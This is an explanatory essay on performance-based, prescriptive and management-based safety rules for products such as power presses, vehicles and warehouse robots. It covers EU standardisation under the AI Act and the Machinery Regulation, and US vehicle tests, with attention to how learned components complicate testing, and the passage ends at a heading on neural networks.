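# Performance-based safety requirements in product regulation and their application to learning systems

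## What a performance-based safety requirement is

A performance-based safety requirement is a legal rule that states the safety result a product must achieve and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. Such rules exist for machinery, medical devices, buildings, railways and nuclear plants, nearly always alongside other kinds of rules. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws that required builders to make the walls of a house solid. In 1993 President Clinton ordered US federal agencies to set performance objectives wherever feasible. Much of EU product safety law similarly sets binding objectives in general terms and puts most of the technical detail elsewhere.

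### One hazard, three rules

A mechanical power press drives a slide down onto sheet metal to cut or shape it, and the slide will crush a hand in its way. A legislator who wants to prevent this can write the rule in three ways.

A prescriptive requirement fixes the design, material or component. For example, *Mechanical power presses*, a US workplace rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), limits openings in a guard to 1/4 inch when the guard is between 1/2 and 1 1/2 inches from the danger point. The maximum opening increases with distance, up to 2 1/8 inches for a guard at least 17 1/2 inches away. An inspector can check these dimensions with a ruler. The drafters chose the widths to keep the fingers of an average-sized hand from reaching the danger point, so the rule relies on an assumption about hand size.

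A performance-based requirement specifies only the result, such as no contact with a part while it moves. Where no more specific standard applies, eCFR's *General requirements for all machines* requires the guarding device to keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone during the operating cycle. A fence, a light beam that stops the machine, or a pair of buttons that occupy both hands might meet this requirement. These US rules bind the employer who runs the machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, places a similar duty on the manufacturer, whose protective devices must make it impossible for people to reach moving parts while they are in motion.

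A management-based requirement obliges the firm to analyse its risks, plan controls and keep records, but fixes neither the design nor the result. For the press, the manufacturer would have to work out how a hand could get under the slide, choose measures against it and document both. The Machinery Regulation also contains such a duty. The manufacturer must determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of injury, decide whether the risk needs reducing and, if so, remove or reduce it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) places management-based rules at the planning stage of a firm's work, prescriptive rules at the acting stage and performance-based rules at the output stage.

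Actual laws mix all three. The US press rule includes a table of openings, but it also requires guards to keep hands and fingers out whichever way the operator reaches, and employers to run an inspection programme with dated and signed records. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Coglianese, 2019) presented an expert committee's findings on safety regulation to advisers of the US pipeline regulator. The committee found that some people call management-based rules "performance-based", and that this makes both kinds of rule harder to evaluate.

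### From "be safe" to a single number

Performance-based rules vary considerably in how specific they are. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, recall a saying at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." Nobody could design or inspect a product from that alone. Coglianese and Nash illustrate the middle ground with rules about vegetation beside a railway line. A loose rule requires the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tight rule requires the railway to keep it at least three feet from the track. The tight rule is easier to check and leaves less to argue about.

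As a performance-based rule becomes more specific, it can become almost the same as a prescriptive one. If a rule specifies the performance of a single pump in an industrial process, the firm may have little choice of pump. A US court made a similar point about cars in 1988, when it said that a requirement that the driver be able to see in the dark is not very different from a requirement that the car have lights. Montgomery and colleagues accept this but argue that infrared equipment might one day let drivers see in the dark more cheaply, and that only the performance-based requirement would let a manufacturer use it.

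The main argument for performance-based rules is that firms can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result, and can use technology that did not exist when the legislator wrote the rule. The drawback is that each firm has to work out for itself how to comply, and small firms in particular may prefer to be told what to do.

It is hard to say how large the advantages are in practice. Coglianese and Nash summarise a 2002 workshop of US officials and researchers, several of whom thought performance standards were probably preferable in the vast majority of situations. But after searching the literature and asking colleagues, Coglianese and Nash could not find a systematic study that compared performance standards with other approaches. Coglianese still reported a shortage of such evidence in 2019. The claims about cost and innovation are therefore plausible inferences from how firms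 behave, and legislators have mostly acted on them without measurements.

Workshop participants agreed fairly widely that performance standards work well when somebody can measure and verify the result. A sensor in a smokestack can record emissions continuously, and the regulator can compare the readings with the limit. No comparable reading exists for a reactor meltdown, or for a fire in a building that has never burned. In those cases engineers have to predict performance with a model, which needs assumptions, for example about how people react to a fire alarm, and cannot cover every scenario. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that firms would present their models and data in whatever way made their own approach look safe. Coglianese and Lazer see a better case for management-based rules when results are hard to monitor, and people now make the same argument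 for AI.

### Injuries and stopping distances

A legal limit on injuries from power presses, such as a maximum number of crushed hands per million hours of operation, would match the purpose of the law most closely but would be hard to apply. A manufacturer cannot count injuries on a machine that it has not yet sold. After the sale, injuries on any one model may be too rare for years to show how safe it is, and they depend partly on training and maintenance at the customer's site. Regulators could also impose penalties only after someone had been injured.

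Most product rules therefore regulate a proxy, a quantity that somebody can measure beforehand and that has a known connection with the harm. The US press rule has a clear example. Employers may protect operators with a presence-sensing device such as a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand interrupts one. The curtain must stand far enough away that the slide stops before the hand arrives:

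*D* > 63 × *T*

Here *D* is the distance in inches from the curtain to the danger point, *T* is the measured stopping time of the press in seconds, and 63 inches per second is the assumed speed of a hand. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs a distance of more than 12.6 inches. If the brake wears and stopping takes 0.3 seconds, the required distance rises to 18.9 inches, and a curtain at 13 inches no longer protects an operator who reaches in fast.

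Montgomery and colleagues follow the economist David Hemenway in dividing a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. In the press rule, the requirement is that the slide must not be moving when a hand reaches it, the criterion is the minimum distance, and the test is to measure stopping time at a given crankshaft position.

Complying with a proxy requirement improves safety only to the extent that the proxy tracks the harm. For example, a press that fully complies can still injure an operator whose hand moves faster than 63 inches per second. To choose a good threshold, regulators have to know how the proxy relates to the harm, and Coglianese and Nash point out that this relation is sometimes poorly understood. A manufacturer may also design for the test and neglect whatever the test leaves out.

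Injury counts are still useful for checking the proxy. Under the eCFR press rule, employers must report any injury at the point of operation within 30 days, including the type of safeguard in use and the cause of the accident. Repeated reports from presses with correctly placed curtains would give regulators reason to doubt the hand-speed figure of 63 inches per second.

### The same ideas in EU product law

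In European product law, an *essential requirement* is a binding safety objective stated in general terms, such as the duty to keep people away from moving parts. However, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to fully meet an objective of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

Essential requirements mostly sit towards the loose end of the range, which can leave a small firm unsure what to build. *Harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, turn the general objective into dimensions, forces, response times and test methods. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the law assumes the product meets the essential requirements the standard covers. Using the standard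 is voluntary, but a manufacturer who meets the objective another way has to show conformity without that presumption. Coglianese and Nash noticed that firms and inspectors can come to treat voluntary codes of practice as prescriptive rules. The presumption gives EU manufacturers a strong reason to treat harmonised standards the same way, so a performance-based law may feel quite prescriptive to the people designing the product.

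*Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the law. For some products, the manufacturer does this alone, through a route that EU-OSHA lists among the regulation's annexes as internal production control. Other products need assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated by a member state. According to a European Parliament summary, outside assessment is compulsory for six categories of higher-risk machinery.

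A product's safety is assessed against its *intended purpose*, the use for which the manufacturer says it is meant. The European Union's Machinery Regulation ties this purpose to the instructions for use and also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. In law, a machine is therefore safe only for a stated use, under conditions that the manufacturer foresaw or should have foreseen.

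### How performance changes after sale

Products changed after sale long before they contained software. Brakes wear, and as the example above shows, a worn brake can make the safety distance too short. The US press rule therefore requires employers to fit a brake monitor where operators feed the press by hand and rely on a light curtain or a similar device. The monitor checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next one if stopping has become too slow for the distance in use. This works because wear affects a single quantity, stopping time, which a machine can measure without anyone's hand being near the press.

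A learned component is harder to monitor in this way. Machine learning makes a program without anyone writing out its rules. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the light curtain with a camera and a program that recognises hands. Developers collect pictures with and without hands, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program tells the two kinds of picture apart well enough. Developers can seldom tell from the parameters which hands the program will miss. They estimate the miss rate by running the program on further pictures, and the estimate holds for hands and workshops like those pictured. After sale, a missed hand may leave no trace in the machine's own data, because the program did not detect it.

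A product with such a component is a learning system, whether or not it keeps learning in use. Its performance can change after sale in three ways.

A *frozen model* is a learned component whose parameters stay fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version. If the customer issues dark gloves or dims the lights, a frozen model may still start to miss hands that it would have found on the day of sale. A change in data or conditions that alters how well a system performs is called *drift*. Drift can also affect products without learned components. Coglianese and Nash describe a building whose owner puts it to a new use, so that the fire-suppression equipment may no longer perform as engineers predicted from the original conditions.

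The manufacturer may also release an update that changes the model's parameters in every unit that installs it. The new model may detect more hands overall but miss some that the old one detected, such as a gloved hand seen from the side. It is not obvious how much evidence the old test results provide about the new model.

Finally, the units may use a *continuously learning model*, which changes its own parameters during use. If one unit operates among bare-handed staff in a bright hall and another among gloved staff in a dim one, then after a year the two machines may react differently to the same hand, even though they were identical when they left the factory. The usual practice of testing a sample and certifying the whole series is then much harder to justify. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable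 at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define.

A quarter-inch opening in a steel guard will normally still measure a quarter of an inch after ten years, and the same ruler can confirm it. For a performance requirement such as "no contact while the part moves," the manufacturer's evidence at the time of sale was a test of particular parameters under particular conditions, and either may have changed since. What must stay constant for a performance requirement to keep its meaning: the parameters, the conditions of use, the test, or only the result?

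## How a legal outcome becomes a testable requirement

An inspector cannot test a requirement such as "no contact while the part moves" until somebody has decided how fast a hand moves, how to measure stopping time and how many failed trials to allow. EU legislators leave most of these decisions to standards committees outside government. In the US, the car safety agency writes them into the rule. If the product contains a learned component, somebody also has to decide which state of the product the test result applies to.

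### The European chain

Until the mid-1980s, European directives often set out a product's technical details, and national governments had to agree on them unanimously. In 1985 the governments adopted the "New Approach". Under it, legislation would contain only essential requirements and European standards would supply the technical details, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman.

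The process starts when the European Parliament and the Council adopt an act. For a power press, this is the Machinery Regulation, which requires that people be kept away from moving parts but does not specify a distance, speed or time.

The Commission then sends a *standardisation request* to one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission issued a first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.

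A technical committee of experts writes the standard, and the numbers appear at this stage. EN ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, gives the minimum distance for a light curtain as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Like the US formula, this one multiplies the stopping time *T* by an assumed hand speed, *K*. It also adds *C*, an allowance for how far a hand can reach between the beams before a beam detects it. For distances up to 500 mm, the 2010 edition sets *K* at 2,000 mm per second. If a press stops in 0.2 seconds and the beams are close enough together that *C* is zero, the required distance is 400 mm. The US rule uses 63 inches per second, so it requires only about 320 mm for the same stopping time. Both rules have the same purpose, but the distances differ because the rules are based on different assumed hand speeds.

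National standards bodies comment and vote on the committee's draft in a public enquiry, then normally hold a second, formal vote. After publication the Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and covers the essential requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

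### Private committees and public law

Assuming a higher hand speed protects more operators, but it means placing the light curtain further from the press, which takes up more floor space and slows the work. Critics of the New Approach object that private bodies are making a value judgment when they choose this speed. For a camera that recognises hands, the committee would have to decide how many hands in a million the program may miss.

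The AI Act makes the objection stronger. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes harmonised standards and the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign of conformity, as long-established tools of product safety. But the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and one of its planned standards deals with bias. It is harder to justify letting engineering experts decide what counts as unfair treatment than letting them set a value for the speed of a hand.

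The EU's Court of Justice has twice treated these standards as more than private documents. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had swollen under a Dublin youth centre and cracked the building. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, because a standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting, monitoring and citing such standards. But it confirmed that manufacturers may prove compliance without following the standard, and that the presumption of conformity did not settle the quality of goods in a private contract.

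In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The Court annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read standards that form part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

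Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, relied on both judgments when it complained to the Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It had also asked the Commission which organisations the experts came from, and the Commission said it held no documents with this information.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity that works by consensus, and that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives. However, seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers without a vote, and it reviews each finished standard before citing it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (decision of 25 November 2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that this review was meaningful,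 but suggested that the Commission press the standards bodies to be more open.

Defenders of the system also point out that standards are voluntary. This answers part of the objection, but some manufacturers face a heavy burden if they depart from the standards. Some sector laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, retains a limit on this option for products that contain high-risk AI. Their manufacturers may avoid outside assessment only if they also apply standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that disagrees with the committee on one point may therefore need a notified body. Although the standard is voluntary in law, most products will still reflect the committee's value judgments.

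### The American route

In US vehicle law, the test is part of the binding regulation. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes a proposal, answers comments and then writes the speeds, test equipment and pass marks into a regulation that anyone can read for free. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some of them and runs the same tests. A manufacturer that considers a test unlawful can ask a court to review it.

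*Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, decided by the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in 1972, established what "objective" means. The Department had required cars to protect occupants in a crash without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. Compliance depended on the forces that instruments recorded in a test dummy. The judges accepted that the Department could demand technology that industry had not yet perfected, but rejected the dummy. Its specification, which came from a private engineering society, had no adequate criterion for how far the neck should bend, allowed different ways of testing the stiffness of the chest, and did not say how to construct the head. Two laboratories could therefore each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and get different results.

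The court held that an objective test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated" and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. Its reasons were partly practical, since a manufacturer that has to certify its own cars needs to know before selling them whether they will pass in the agency's laboratory.

It is unclear whether a system that has changed between two runs can satisfy this definition. The judges were dealing with variation in the measuring device, but a learned component can make the product itself vary.

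A frozen model causes little difficulty for repeatable testing, because it produces practically the same output each time it receives the same camera images. On a real test track the images will vary slightly between runs, but so will tyre temperature and road grip, and test procedures already set tolerances for those. If the manufacturer releases an update, the test remains repeatable for each version as long as the record states which version was tested.

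The first test run of a continuously learning model may alter its parameters, so that the second run tests a different system. Testers could avoid this by loading a saved copy of the parameters before each run. The test would then give repeatable results and would probably be objective in the *Chrysler* sense, but the results would describe only the saved copy. A car that had been learning on the road for a year might brake differently, and the manufacturer would be unable to tell in advance whether that car would pass, which was the court's concern. The definition therefore does not exclude learning systems, but a test of a continuously learning one can meet it while providing little information about the cars people are driving.

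### Two vehicle rules

Even for products without machine learning, a repeatable test may cover too little. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 126, which NHTSA issued in 2007, requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding out of control.

In the main test, a car coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other, holds it for half a second and straightens it. One second after the steering ends, the car's rate of rotation must be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. A manufacturer could meet these limits by making the car barely respond to the wheel, so the rule also requires lighter vehicles to move at least six feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of steering.

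This test shows whether a car spins, but not whether the system helps when the front wheels lose grip and the car ploughs straight on. NHTSA had no satisfactory test for that. The agency was also concerned that manufacturers could pass a single manoeuvre by retuning the suspension, without fitting stability control. It therefore supplemented the performance-based requirement with a prescriptive definition of the equipment. The system must be able to brake each wheel separately, compare the car's rotation with the driver's steering, estimate sideways slip and adjust engine torque, and it must work at nearly all speeds.

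Prescribing a mechanism to prevent skids worked because engineers knew which mechanism did so and could describe it. Nobody can write a comparable definition of the part of a trained network that recognises a gloved hand. A regulator could still prescribe components around the network, such as a second sensor of a different type.

FMVSS 127, published in May 2024, covers automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. NHTSA wrote it without regard to how the car detects an obstacle, but manufacturers rely largely on learned perception, mostly from cameras, often combined with radar. The rule requires the car to avoid any contact at these speeds:

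| Test | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| Stopped or slower car ahead, driver does not brake | 80 km/h (50 mph) |
| Stopped or slower car ahead, driver brakes too weakly | 100 km/h (62 mph) |
| Pedestrian, depending on the scenario | up to 65 km/h (40 mph) |

The pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in darkness. In two further tests, the car drives over a steel plate or between parked cars and must not brake hard. Commenters asked NHTSA to accept an occasional failed run, as its consumer rating programme does, but the agency refused, so a car can fail because of a single contact.

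The rule shows that a regulator can set a numerical requirement for learned perception without mentioning machine learning. Its weakness is that the test obstacles are limited to a standard car-shaped target and adult and child mannequins, and a developer can include pictures of those mannequins in the training data. Good results with mannequins are weaker evidence of how the system will respond to a person carrying an umbrella or sitting in a wheelchair. NHTSA partly addressed this by requiring the system to brake beyond the tested range, at speeds up to about 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, though it doesn't have to avoid contact there.

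The published rule gives most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that avoiding all contact at up to 62 mph was not practicable with available technology, and in January 2025 it asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The figures may therefore change before manufacturers have to meet them.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

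The AI Act regulates a system's accuracy directly but sets no numerical threshold. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Robustness here means withstanding errors, faults and unexpected conditions. The same wording covers systems used to guard machines, read scans and rank job applicants, and no single error rate would suit all of them.

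The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, has to set the numbers. Its instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the measure used. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance and suited to the intended purpose. If power presses were regulated this way, each manufacturer would choose its own hand speed and print it in the manual. An authority could still find the chosen level inappropriate, but it would have to argue this separately in each case.

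Article 15's duty to perform consistently partly settles what must stay constant in a learning system. The parameters may change, but the level of performance must be maintained. The article does not specify how much variation is acceptable. If a detector finds 99.2% of hands at sale and 98.9% two years later, it now misses 11 hands in a thousand instead of 8. The provider and an injured operator might disagree about whether that performance is consistent.

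Article 15 also requires providers of systems that go on learning after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. Suppose the press camera labels and stores each image, then later trains on those images and labels. Whenever it misses a dark glove, it labels the image "no hand", and the next round of training makes it more likely to miss dark gloves. The provider could reduce this risk by having people check a sample of the labels.

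The sentence covers only one way learning can go wrong. A unit that trains on correctly labelled images from a single bright workshop may get worse at recognising hands in dim light, even though no biased output is involved. Only the general duties of consistency and robustness would apply to that unit.

### How far the standards have come

European standards were supposed to make words like "appropriate" testable. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 15, so the standards are still needed. In an essay on why they are late, Smith points to the need for consensus in a large and varied committee and to the Commission's requests for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The hand-speed committee could consult measurements of hands, but a committee on the robustness of AI in general has nothing so simple to measure.

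In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote, and that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The first draft to go to enquiry after the announcement, on quality management, failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that it drew 1,288 comments and missed the approval thresholds for both the number of countries in favour and their weighted population.

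The committee revised the draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance company, reports that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. EN 18286 is a management-based standard because it sets out how a provider should organise quality management. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but this does not cover whether its product detects enough hands.

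The standards on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. In February 2026 the committee had a joint draft on both subjects about to go to the Commission for review. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, showed only logging, transparency and human oversight as parts of that series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate accuracy standard, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. Drafts on other subjects are further along, such as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in May.

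Even a finished accuracy standard might not set a required level of accuracy for the press camera. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned standard as not specific to any sector. The standard will probably cover how providers should choose and report a measure of accuracy, and leave the acceptable level to them or to later standards for particular products.

### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

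Providers were due to meet most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed both dates. According to its preamble, the European Union did this because neither the standards nor the national authorities that were to supervise the Act were ready on time.

The new start dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on why a system counts as high-risk. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a product safety law listed in Annex I, if that law requires outside assessment. The Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of standards and other support, with these two dates as the latest possible.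 Parliament and the Council made them fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the accuracy standard is unfinished.

The regulation also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the sector's own law, but most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so its requirements have to be written into the sector's law. The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, rules it adopts under powers the legislators have given it. Parliament or the Council can block such an act by objecting within two months, or four if either asks for an extension. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

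Medical devices stay in Section A, though a pending reform of EU device law could change that. From August 2028, their manufacturers will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where a Section A law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
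| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force and machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products in Section A, including medical devices; AI additions to the Machinery Regulation must apply by this date |

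As the table shows, the Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 without the AI additions, possibly for a little over eighteen months. It already contains some requirements on learned functions. But unless the Commission acts early, a manufacturer could sell a press with a learned hand detector in March 2028 without meeting any equivalent of Article 15. That press would not normally have to meet the additions later, because EU product law generally judges a machine by the rules in force when the manufacturer places it on the market.

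The postponement accounts for most of this interval. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would also have started in August 2028. Under the original timetable they would have started in August 2027, about six months after the Machinery Regulation. The move adds a different risk, because the additions to the Machinery Regulation depend on the Commission drafting them in time and on neither Parliament nor the Council objecting, whereas a date in the AI Act takes effect without further action. The legislators provided no fallback in case the additions are late.

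Until the Commission cites machinery standards on AI, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards to obtain a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has so far cited only one AI Act standard, on quality management, so this does not yet help manufacturers show that a hand detector is accurate enough.

The Commission's original proposal did not include the move. Legislators added it during the negotiations, after machinery manufacturers had asked for it through associations such as Germany's VDMA. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council argue that the two laws might overlap, that machinery has particular features, and that a single sector law would be simpler for AI-enabled machines. A press manufacturer would benefit from one set of requirements and one assessment.

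The same preamble contains a good argument against the move. Parliament and the Council state that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and that it complements the product laws "without duplicating them". They add that manufacturers can already combine the AI Act's risk and quality management with what their sector's law requires. If so, the laws overlapped less than the case for the move suggests. Separate sector rules could also come to set different accuracy requirements for similar learned detectors, such as one on a press and one in a medical device. The legislators tried to prevent this by requiring a level of protection for machinery consistent with the AI Act. Because Article 15 has no agreed test yet, it is hard to judge whether the Commission can write "consistent" protection into the Machinery Regulation.

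## Machinery: reliability targets and fixed limits for learned functions

Machinery engineers specify how dependable a protective measure must be by setting a numerical limit on how often, per hour of operation, the equipment that stops the machine may fail dangerously. This works well for scanners, relays and brakes, but less well when a neural network (a learned component made of many layers of simple calculations) has to recognise the person the machine must stop for.

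Consider a warehouse robot that carries loads of up to 500 kg along aisles where people also walk. It travels at up to 1.5 metres per second and must stop when a person enters its path.

### From hazard to safety function

ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, follows much the same steps as the Machinery Regulation. For a warehouse robot, the limits of use might be flat indoor floors and trained staff, and foreseeable misuse would include a worker taking a short cut across a robot aisle. The hazards are running over a foot, pinning someone against a rack and dropping its load. The manufacturer then estimates the risk from each hazard and decides whether to reduce it.

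Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to address hazards in a fixed order. They must first eliminate the hazard or minimize it through design, then add protective devices against the remaining risk, and finally warn users about any risk that is still left. For the robot, separate aisles and a lower top speed therefore come before a scanner and brakes, and floor markings and training come last. The manufacturer must consider a slower robot even if a better detector is available.

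Stopping for a person is a *safety function*, a function that reduces a risk and whose failure would increase it. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires a detailed specification of each safety function. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, summarises the standard's current edition. For the robot, the specification would name the trigger (a person within a set distance), the reaction (cut drive power and brake) and the time allowed between them. It would also cover what happens if the battery fails, when the robot may start again, and how reliable the function must be.

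### Choosing a performance level

ISO 13849-1 expresses this reliability as a *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The designer finds the required level by answering three questions. How severe is the likely injury? How often or how long are people exposed? Can they avoid the harm once the danger arises? If the injury would be serious, the answers lead to these levels:

| Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
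|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Frequent or long | d | e |

A 500 kg robot can break a leg, and warehouse staff encounter it all day. If the aisles are wide and people can hear it coming, they can usually step aside, so the required performance level is d.

The third answer is open to argument. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition lists five factors to consider, and any one of three is enough to treat avoidance as scarcely possible: the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or people can't easily perceive it. A quiet robot that comes round the end of a rack might be hard to perceive, which would raise the required level to e. A designer who can justify in writing that the hazardous event is improbable may also lower the level by one. Two competent engineers could therefore reach different levels for the same robot. Standards for particular products remove some of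 this discretion. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, sets level d for detecting people.

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Many component makers use *safety integrity levels* (SILs) instead, which come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery. The two scales match as follows:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level |
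|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, for rates below 10⁻⁸, which the machinery standards do not use.

A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to work when needed. A broken scanner is dangerous if it reports a clear path, but causes only a delay if it stops the robot. At the weak end of level d, a robot has one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have about five such failures annually, or about one every two years at the strong end. Most would injure nobody, because a person would also have to step in front of the robot before anyone noticed the fault.

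The performance level is a fairly pure performance-based requirement. It sets a failure rate and lets the manufacturer choose the sensors, processors and brakes.

### What the calculation covers

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens show how engineers build up the figure. They divide a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction, and cite a company example for an emergency stop. Detection has 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. Evaluation has 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, the sum of the figures for a safety controller and its input and output modules. Together these two parts fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours, well within level e. The reaction part, two switches that cut the power, adds its own figure.

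The rates for the warehouse robot's parts are added in the same way. If its laser scanner has a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, its controller 5 × 10⁻⁹ and its brakes 6 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 1.45 × 10⁻⁷, which falls within level d.

Four inputs determine the figure for each part:

- How long the components last on average before a dangerous failure. For brakes and switches this depends on how often they operate.
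- The architecture, which ISO 13849-1 sorts into categories. In category 3, one fault must not disable the safety function, so the robot would usually need two channels, each able to stop it alone.
- Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system itself detects. A share of 60% counts as low and 99% as high.
- Protection against a common cause, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels at once. The designer must score at least 65 points on a list of precautions.

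All of this concerns random hardware failures, in which a working part breaks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international document on AI in safety functions, contrasts these with *systematic failures*, which follow from a mistake in design or manufacture and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. If a programmer forgets to handle objects closer than 10 cm, every robot in the fleet has the same fault from the first day, and there is no hourly failure rate to look up. The full text of TR 5469 appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

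The standards therefore control software through the way people develop it. Engineers write a specification, break it into parts, write the code, and test each part against its specification. They review and record every step. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 also requires a plan for managing safety throughout the project, and its annex lists the mandatory and recommended software measures for each performance level. These are management-based requirements. "Level d" thus combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a disciplined development process for the software.

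The combination is convincing for a laser scanner. Its logic may be little more than "if any measured distance is shorter than the limit, cut the power", so a reviewer can compare each line with the specification and a tester can try every branch.

### Replacing the logic with a neural network

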